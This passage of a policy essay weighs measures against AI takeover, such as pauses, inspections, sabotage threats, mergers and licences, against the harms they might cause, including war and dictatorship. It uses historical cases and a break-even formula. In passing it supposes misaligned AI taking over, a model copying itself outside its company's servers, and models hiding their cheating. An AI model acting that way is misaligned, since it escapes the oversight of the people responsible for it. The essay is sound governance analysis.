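Some invented figures illustrate how often a state might act by mistake. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is running a forbidden project. Spies detect 80% of real projects but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. In 1,000 such years, they would raise 40 true alarms and 95 false ones, so about 70% of the alarms would be false.

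A false alarm could lead to war in a few steps:

1. A government notices that its rival has built a huge data centre and that the rival's best researchers have stopped publishing. It concludes that a bid for superintelligence has begun.
2. It damages the site with a cyberattack. In fact, the site was running ordinary commercial services.
3. The rival sees an unprovoked attack on its economy and cannot tell whether an invasion will follow. It retaliates against the first country's data centres.
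4. The first government takes the retaliation as proof that the project was real, and fires missiles at the site.
5. People die, and both governments now have nuclear forces on alert.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states explain their escalation ladder in advance, so that a rival recognises a limited attack as limited. They also propose building large AI data centres far from cities, so that fewer people die in a strike, and leaving ordinary AI services alone, using inspections to distinguish them from dangerous projects. The first two measures would limit the harm from a mistake, but making one less likely requires better information.

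Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest that sabotage can avoid starting a war but may not stop the work. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges. No war followed, but Iran soon replaced the centrifuges. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear weapons programme. An AI developer could likewise restore its model from a copy and continue work somewhere harder to find.

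### The invasion of Iraq as precaution

The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. In *Precaution Against Terrorism*, Stern and Wiener (2006) treat the war as a case of the precautionary principle, which environmental regulators use to justify acting before they have proof of harm. The American security strategy of September 2002 called for action against threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain.

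The reasoning wasn't foolish, because a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would kill 500,000 people amounts to 5,000 expected deaths a year. A cheap and effective remedy would be worth using even though the attack would probably never happen. But the invasion was expensive, and nobody appears to have analysed its side effects carefully beforehand.

The two governments also shifted the burden of proof by demanding that Saddam Hussein show that Iraq had no chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, instead of showing that it did. He could hardly have succeeded. If he had handed over some weapons, his accusers would have suspected that he was hiding more, and if he had said there were none, they would have accused him of stonewalling. UN inspectors returned in 2002 and found nothing, but this did not persuade American intelligence agencies. After the war, American investigators concluded that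 Iraq had essentially destroyed its weapons capacity soon after the 1991 Gulf War.

Earlier mistakes had made this one more likely. Intelligence agencies had underestimated several weapons programmes, including Iraq's in 1991, and had failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, so their analysts had good reason to fear missing another threat. An agency monitoring AI that had overlooked one dangerous project might overreact to the next suspicion in the same way.

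Before the Iraq war, the economist Steven Davis and his colleagues forecast that it would cost about $125 billion and cause 35,000 deaths over some 30 years. Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec estimated that the first three years alone cost $268 billion and caused 32,000 deaths. Both analyses credited the war with saving about 10,000 Iraqis a year from Saddam's government, a large ancillary benefit that depended on the country not becoming as violent without him. Davis and his colleagues also credited the war with avoiding $50 billion in damage from another attack like those of 11 September, but neither study estimated how much the war might increase terrorism. Estimates of civilian deaths also differ widely. A count based on published reports found about 24,000 by June 2005, while a household survey estimated around 100,000 by October 2004.

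Stern and Wiener stress that adversaries respond to precautions. The occupation of Iraq helped terrorist groups to recruit. During the chaos, looters took 380 tons of high explosives that international inspectors had sealed. Iran and North Korea may have hurried to build weapons to deter a similar attack. Libya gave up its nuclear programme soon after the invasion, though it had sought a deal for years. A false alarm can also lead other governments to ignore a later warning that is true.

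Ordinary people also respond to attacks. Many Americans drove instead of flying after the September 2001 attacks, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,600 extra road deaths within a year. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001 and possibly 2,300 in all. Jenny Su and colleagues found the increase mainly in the Northeast and suspected that stress and impaired driving caused it more than extra miles did.

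Most of these deaths were a side effect of fear, but the precautions themselves caused some. Blalock and colleagues found that new baggage screening reduced passenger numbers by about 6% and led to about 129 more road deaths in the last three months of 2002. Stern and Wiener note that airport security could also have the opposite effect if it made people feel safe enough to fly.

Even if Iraq had had the weapons, the invasion might still have done more harm than good. That risk is greater for a strike on a Chinese or American data centre, because both countries have nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq could not seriously retaliate against the United States. The accused would also find it even harder to prove their innocence than Iraq did, because a forbidden training run leaves no factory or stockpile behind, only files that somebody can copy and delete.

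### Triggers, inspections and expiry dates

If states agree on a trigger, they know in advance which acts will lead to which response. Dangerous capability is a poor trigger because people can keep arguing about whether a model has it. Anthropic (2026) found its own preset capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but this did not prove that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took longer, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. States could more easily agree on a trigger they can observe, such as an unregistered group of chips or a refusal to admit inspectors.

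An essay on nuclear risk published by CSIS, an American think tank, warns that a clear red line can encourage a rival to go right up to it. A vague line may produce more caution but also more misunderstandings. For AI, a clear line set well below the point of danger seems better, because an accidental war would be worse than some activity just below the limit. The line would have to move as algorithms improved.

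Reciprocal inspection lets each side examine the other's facilities on the same terms. In the earlier example, suppose inspectors check a site after every alarm, confirm 80% of the real projects and clear 90% of the innocent sites. False alarms would fall from 95 to about 10 and true ones from 40 to 32, so most of the remaining alarms would be real. But the two checks together would miss 18 of the 50 forbidden projects, up from 10 with spies alone, so a state might continue watching a site that inspectors had cleared.

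Inspection also makes honest restraint easier to recognise. According to the CSIS essay, the Soviet Union accelerated its biological weapons work in response to the American push for a ban, apparently because it suspected a hidden motive. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system that could have settled such suspicions. Third parties can help if neither side trusts the other's inspectors. Technology for verifying what chips are doing would expose fewer of each side's secrets to the other.

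A limited agreement might be easier to reach than a full treaty. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects are nearly level when dangerous systems are about to appear, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres are idle. Neither would lose its position or have to accept an open-ended ban.

An expiry date reduces the danger that a temporary pause becomes permanent, or that officials keep emergency powers after the reason for them has gone. But developers who know the date can stockpile chips and prepare to train as soon as it passes. The pause should therefore end in steps, with a limit on training that rises gradually and inspections that continue after the ban has lapsed. Governments would also need a way to renew the pause if alignment research had made too little progress. Requiring every member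 to agree would let a single government block renewal and allow training to resume, while automatic renewal would defeat the purpose of an expiry date. Renewal by a large majority, for no more than a year at a time and after a public review of the evidence, would avoid both problems, but a great power that lost the vote could still leave the agreement.

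## Weighing the policies against the harms they cause

A government that votes on renewing a pause has to compare the danger of restarting with the harm of continuing the restrictions. Every other measure against rogue AI calls for the same comparison. In Graham and Wiener's terms, replacing the risk of an AI takeover with the risk of a lasting dictatorship is a risk substitution, because both would affect nearly everyone. A side effect that opens another route to losing control is a risk offset.

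| Measure | Type of tradeoff | Main countervailing risk | Ancillary benefit | Can people reverse the harm? | Evidence about the side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI project | Substitution | Rule by the few who control it | Fewer networks to defend against thieves | Hardly, once competitors have gone | Argument; the closest precedent, the Baruch Plan, never took effect |
| Alignment techniques | Substitution and offset | Obedient AI in bad hands; models that hide their cheating | More reliable products | Partly; developers can drop a method, but others may keep using it | Small experiments on hidden cheating; argument about misuse |
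| Secrecy | Offset | Too few people to notice a misaligned model | Criminals get dangerous tools later | Yes, if publication comes in time | Outside testers found flaws that insiders had missed |
| Compute controls | Transformation | Surveillance, dependence on large firms, foreign chip industries | Records that might expose a planned coup | Thresholds yes, foreign factories no | Good market data, disputed causes |
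| Licences | Transformation | Delays to useful models; political favours | Fewer models that help hackers | Yes in law, less easily in politics | Decades of drug data; a few AI cases from 2026 |
| Pause by one company or country | Offset | Less careful developers take the lead | More time to adapt to existing AI | Partly; a lost lead may not return | Argument and rough estimates of leads |
| Treaty to pause | Substitution | A permanent apparatus of enforcement | Slower job losses and fewer new tools for cyberattacks | Yes, if the treaty really expires | Comparison with arms control |
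| Threats of sabotage | Substitution | War | Deters attempts to dominate other states | A threat yes, a war no | A few past attacks on nuclear sites |

The evidence is best for the policies' mildest side effects. Economists have decades of data on delayed medicines, but nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup or a war over a data centre. An analyst who counted only measured harms would leave out the worst ones. Including them requires estimates, and doing the arithmetic at least shows which estimates matter.

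### A break-even formula

Suppose a catastrophe from misaligned AI has probability m, and a policy cuts that probability by a fraction r. The benefit is m·r. Suppose the policy also adds s to the probability that a small group seizes power for good, and that such a seizure is k times as bad as the catastrophe. The policy breaks even when the harm, k·s, equals the benefit:

s = m·r / k

With m = 10%, r = 20% and k = 0.5, the policy makes the catastrophe two percentage points less likely, so it breaks even if it makes a seizure of power four points more likely. With m = 1%, it breaks even at 0.4 points. These inputs are illustrative; nobody has measured any of them, and the results depend heavily on them. The next table keeps r at 20% and shows the break-even increase in percentage points.

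| Probability of catastrophe (m) | Seizure half as bad (k = 0.5) | Equally bad (k = 1) | Twice as bad (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Halving r, the policy's effectiveness, would halve every figure, so r matters as much as m, the size of the danger. People who argue about AI policy spend far more time on m. If a policy provokes a foreign rival into racing and so makes a catastrophe more likely, r is negative and the policy cannot justify any added risk of a seizure.

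The formula can also be used to find how high m must be for a policy to be worthwhile. The earlier example assumed that merging all AI companies would cut takeover risk by a fifth and raise the risk of a coup by five percentage points. Such a merger is worthwhile only if m is above 12.5% when k is 0.5, above 25% when k is 1, and above 50% when k is 2. Paul Christiano's estimate of about even odds at full speed is above the first two thresholds and roughly equal to the third. Tom Davidson's estimate of about 10% is below all three.

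Other side effects also reduce the allowance for added seizure risk. Suppose a policy prevents two points of catastrophe risk but adds ten points to the risk of a war one-tenth as bad as the catastrophe. The added war risk offsets one of the two points, leaving an allowance of only two points of seizure risk at k = 0.5. Side benefits increase the allowance in the same way.

### When the two dangers are linked

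After an AI takeover, no human group could seize power, so the two disasters exclude each other in that sense. The formula still holds if s is the change in the overall probability of a seizure. But forecasters usually estimate the chance of a coup assuming that people still control AI, and that estimate can rise further before the policy breaks even. Suppose it starts at 5%, with r = 20% and k = 0.5 as before. If m is 10%, it can rise to about 9.2%, close to the simple answer of 9%. If m is 50%, it can rise to 37.5%, an increase of 32.5 points instead of 20, because even with the policy there is a 40% chance of a takeover, which would leave people no power to seize.

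Other links reduce the allowance. For instance, someone who seized power might dismiss the people responsible for safety and then lose control of the AI. If a fifth of seizures ended that way, the average seizure would be 0.6 times as bad as a takeover instead of 0.5, and the allowance in the first example would fall from 4 points to 3.3.

Preventing a takeover can also create an opportunity for a coup, since an AI system that obeys people will obey whoever commands it. If a quarter of the prevented takeovers led to seizures of power instead, the benefit would shrink from 2 points to 1.75, and the policy could add only 3.5 points of seizure risk by other routes before the harm cancelled the benefit.

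Both dangers require very capable AI, so a pause also delays that AI for would-be dictators. If this delay lowered the chance of a seizure by one percentage point, the pause's enforcement system could add five points of risk instead of four before the pause did more harm than good. A merger has this advantage only if it also slows development.

### What 272 experts expected

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent attempt to quantify and compare these dangers, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. (This is Jess Graham, not Wiener's co-author.) They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

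The experts considered 24 AI risks over the five years to September 2030. For each risk in their own field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm such as authoritarian lock-in. They did this once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

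| Risk | Experts in the field | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 17% | 7% |

The experts thus expected pragmatic measures to reduce all three dangers together. This does not show that there is no tradeoff, because the study did not specify the measures. One expert may have imagined protection for whistleblowers and another a licensing agency, and few would call a forced merger or a missile threat pragmatic. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not examine side effects. The estimates are still informative, because the expected chance fell less for centralised power (about two-fifths) than for misalignment (nearly half) or competition (almost three-fifths). One participant explained that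 AI companies are often the best placed to capture the technology's benefits, and that technical measures alone can hardly change this.

The estimates cannot be used directly in the break-even formula, because a loss of $100 billion is far less severe than extinction and the study's category of centralised power includes an unfair distribution of wealth as well as dictatorship. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold near 800 million deaths produced estimates for 2030 of 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel may also have been unusually worried, because some members nominated themselves and all of them rated risks they had chosen to work on. About 79% came from Europe or North America. But they finished before the rapid progress of 2026, which might have led them to raise their estimates.

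The study's scale doesn't help in choosing k either, because it puts authoritarian lock-in and extinction on the same level as a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues remark that lock-in may be closer to more than 100 million deaths.

### Extinction and permanent tyranny

People who count only those now alive will probably choose a k below 1, since most people would rather live under a dictator than die. For someone who also counts future generations, k depends on how much of humanity's future the dictatorship would take up. If it never ended, k would be 0.5 if life under it were half as good as life in freedom, 1 if that life were worth nothing, and higher still if it were worse than not existing. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* treats a perpetual dystopia as at least as bad as extinction.

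Duration matters even more than the quality of life. Huemer (2020) makes a rough guess that humanity could last another million years. A thousand-year tyranny would take up 0.1% of that time, so k would be at most about 0.001 unless life under it were worse than nothing. The allowance in the first example would then exceed 100 points, so no increase in the risk of tyranny could outweigh the benefit. But if a tyranny that made life worthless had a 5% chance of lasting the whole million years, k would be about 0.05 and the allowance about 40 points. Over such a long period, the comparison depends almost entirely on whether a tyranny could become permanent.

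In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether past ones simply had bad luck. Hitler's regime fell to foreign armies in less than 13 years, and China began to relax its controls after Mao died and Deng Xiaoping took over. Caplan thinks the main problem for such regimes is succession, because the next leader may not share the founder's beliefs, especially if he has seen freer countries. A world government would have no freer neighbours and no foreign army to fear. A dictator whose soldiers and officials were machines could also order them to preserve his system after his death, which might solve the succession problem. *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. Caplan called this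 guesswork, and he wrote it long before today's AI.

*Could a permanent global totalitarian state ever be permanent?*, by an evolutionary psychologist, questions whether any society could stay the same for tens of thousands of generations, because its people would evolve and might become better at resisting. This is a fair objection to the word "permanent", but even ten thousand generations would take about 250,000 years, a quarter of Huemer's million, so k would still be substantial even if a tyranny ended for this reason.

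By contrast, Nick Bostrom worries that the world may have too little central control. His vulnerable world hypothesis, which *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes in full, holds that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing terrible crimes, no authority can make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and among billions of people a few would destroy civilisation if they could. His main example is a world where anyone can easily make a nuclear bomb. The first real bombs cost over $20 billion in today's money, but nobody in 1930 could have known they would be so difficult to make.

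Bostrom concludes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that this is a reason to strengthen surveillance and preventive policing, but he does not call it decisive. A reply to Maxwell Tabarrok's critical essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022) quotes Bostrom as saying that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. The reply also points out that Bostrom goes on to discuss the dangers of surveillance and global government.

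If Bostrom is right, strong central control could stop other destructive inventions as well as misaligned AI. The allowance in the first example would rise from four points to five if such control lowered the probability of those other disasters by half a percentage point. Caplan fears that people will use this kind of reasoning to justify a world government that then becomes the greater catastrophe. The two arguments are compatible, and Bostrom's benefit and Caplan's risk both belong in the calculation.

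Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen also takes it seriously, and observes that an invention's danger depends partly on the world around it. For example, whether a new germ can start a pandemic depends on people's immunity. Better defences could therefore make the world less vulnerable without giving anyone more power over it.

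### Harms that people can undo

The formula fully counts only lasting seizures of power. If other people could undo half of all seizures before they became permanent, and those did little damage, the allowance would double from four points to eight. This is a strong reason to prefer measures that leave courts, competitors and foreign governments able to resist.

Making the measure itself easy to end is less clearly an advantage. Suppose the danger of a catastrophe is spread evenly over ten years and a policy expires after two. The policy then lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.4 points instead of two, and the allowance for added seizure risk falls from four points to 0.8. The expiry date is worthwhile only if it removes more than four-fifths of that added risk. A renewable policy keeps more of its protection, provided governments renew it while the danger remains.

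Reversibility does not always favour doing nothing, because a government can end a needless pause but cannot regain control over a superintelligence. Some precautions are equally irreversible, such as a merger that made a dictatorship permanent.

### Objections to the arithmetic

Narayanan and Kapoor object to this approach in *AI as Normal Technology*. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. There is no useful record or precise model of AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. A policy's effects are just as uncertain, including whether it makes catastrophe more or less likely.

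They also object on principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence restricts freedom in a way that publicly funding better defences does not, and nobody knows how to quantify that difference.

The formula does not answer the second objection. It answers the first only partly, but it is useful because it can show what a supporter of a policy has to believe, even if nobody knows the truth. An official who favours the merger described above at k = 0.5 has to believe that m is above 12.5%, and other people can ask why. Opponents of restrictions also depend on such a judgement, since someone who thought takeover at least 50% likely would hardly reject a policy that halved the risk merely because the estimate lacked a firm basis.

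James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is more concerned about tiny probabilities. In *Rules for Robots* (2023), he warns against "Pascal's mugging", the argument that the slightest reduction in the chance of human extinction justifies any sacrifice. Huemer's figures illustrate the problem. If eight billion people are alive at any time and each lives 80 years, 100 trillion people will live over a million years, so a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. If one counts only the eight billion people alive today, the expected loss is 8,000 lives.

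Broughel recommends asking for evidence that the danger exists and that the policy would reduce it, instead of relying on the multiplication. This is good advice for speculative disasters that nobody can rule out, but less useful for a danger to which more than half of 1,580 AI researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, though a survey of opinion is not the kind of evidence he has in mind. He accepts that strict rules make sense when harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make it easy to produce dangerous germs.

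### Different weights, different policies

The next table applies the formula to three invented policies. The first strengthens society's defences, which cuts takeover risk by 10% and makes a seizure of power one percentage point less likely. The second is a pause with inspections, which cuts takeover risk by 30% but makes a seizure two points more likely. The third puts all frontier AI under one authority, which cuts takeover risk by 50% but makes a seizure ten points more likely. The table shows each policy's net benefit in percentage points of catastrophic risk avoided.

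| View | m | k | Better defences | Inspected pause | Central control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover is the main danger | 50% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 14 | 20 |
| Takeover is a serious danger | 10% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Permanent tyranny is just as bad | 10% | 1 | 2 | 1 | −5 |
| Takeover is unlikely | 1% | 1 | 1.1 | −1.7 | −9.5 |

People who give priority to preventing takeover can rationally accept a large increase in the risk of dictatorship. But in the top row, central control comes out ahead only because it is assumed to halve takeover risk. If it cut the risk by less than 38%, the pause would be better. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce takeover risk by much, so even someone who shares Christiano's fears has reason to consider the pause first.

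The third row represents people who fear concentrated power as much as AI takeover. They assign the same probabilities as people in the second row, but they prefer better defences to a pause and see central control as harmful. More research on AI would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how bad a tyranny would be. The options can also be combined. Better defences have a positive result in every row, so supporters of a pause would normally want both.

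Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar preference without the numbers. They favour resilience, or preparing society to limit the damage from shocks it cannot foresee. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who has powerful AI through export controls, licences or bans on open weights. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they create single points of failure. If thousands of products depend on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows.

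They divide resilience into four groups of policies. Three should help whatever AI turns out to be:

- protecting democratic institutions such as a free press
- building expertise, through research funding, transparency rules and technical staff in government
- early warning systems, reports of incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and better tools for defenders

The fourth group includes promoting competition and open models. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, but recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Changing course would not, however, bring back model weights already published. Their view of the danger matters most for this group. If open models raised takeover risk by a tenth and made a seizure of power one point less likely, the policy would have a net benefit of 0.9 points with the values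 in the bottom row of the table, but a net harm of 4.5 points with those in the top row.

Broughel would make resilience the default as well. He sets out eight possible situations, according to whether human-level AI is feasible, how dangerous it is and how much prevention would cost. He judges resilience the better choice in four of them and says either approach could be better in the other four. But the eight situations are not equally likely, and the result depends largely on how he classified them. For example, he lists the case where a catastrophe is likely and cheap to prevent as undecided, although prevention would seem the obvious choice. His reason is that restrictions may hold back careful developers while criminals and hostile states carry on. A pause by one country has the same displacement problem.

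### Who should do the weighing

No American agency has the job of comparing all these risks. The Commerce Department controls chip exports, the National Security Agency measures AI models' hacking ability, and the Pentagon negotiates its own contracts. An official in any of them could carry out a policy competently without considering whether it would make a coup easier.

In 2006 Stern and Wiener found a similar gap in counterterrorism. Since 1981 a White House office has reviewed the costs and benefits of new regulations, and it can return a badly analysed rule to the agency that wrote it. They found no equivalent for military action or other measures against terrorism, although the Pentagon had helped introduce such analysis to government in the 1960s. They proposed an expert body that would examine the risk a measure targets and the measure's side effects, side benefits and costs before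 the president acted, then check the results afterwards. It could belong to the National Security Council, the existing regulatory office or a joint group, and the UN Security Council would need a counterpart.

Stern and Wiener reject the objection that a fast-moving threat leaves no time for analysis. They argue that the invasion of Iraq took months to prepare, and that officials can analyse likely situations in advance and update the work when one arises. For AI, a review body could work out now, rather than improvise in a few hours, what a government should do if a company reported that a model had copied itself outside the company's servers, or if spies reported a secret training run abroad.

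Graham and Wiener had already suggested a council of risk analysts that would anticipate new tradeoffs and settle those involving more than one agency. Wiener notes that the World Bank cited the idea in 2014 when it recommended national risk boards. Such a council seems well suited to chip controls and licences, whose side effects fall under several departments.

A council inside the White House would be much less suitable for judging a single national AI project, because the main danger is that a president might misuse it. Its members could hardly give an honest estimate of that danger to the person who could dismiss them. The review would have to come from a body that answered to Congress or the courts and published its assumptions, so that outsiders could substitute their own values of m and k. It should also include people who speak for the public, because those who choose the policy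 are mostly not those who would suffer most from a mistake. The experts in the Delphi study rated AI users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to almost every risk, but assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and governments.

Scheduled revision can correct some mistakes that the first review misses, but the interval of five or ten years that Wiener mentions is too long for AI. At the highest estimate of training efficiency cited earlier, the compute needed for a given capability falls almost 8,000-fold in five years. A yearly review, with thresholds that fall automatically on a published schedule between reviews, would suit the technology better. But frequent changes make planning harder for companies, and each review gives lobbyists another opportunity.

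Broughel suggests that licensing laws should expire unless there is strong evidence that they are working. Such evidence is hard to get for a licence meant to prevent a rare catastrophe. If the danger is 10% over ten years, there will probably be no catastrophe in any given year, with or without the licence. A strict demand for proof would therefore end effective schemes as well as ineffective ones. A fairer test would use results that officials can observe every year, such as how many faults the reviews found, whether they caught faults that outside experts had planted, and how long they delayed harmless models.

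An expiry clause is most useful for a licence or a limit on training, because companies can go back to what they were doing once the law lapses. It would do little to undo a merger, because the separate companies would no longer exist and the people in charge of the merged project would hold the models, the chips and most of the expertise needed to start new companies.
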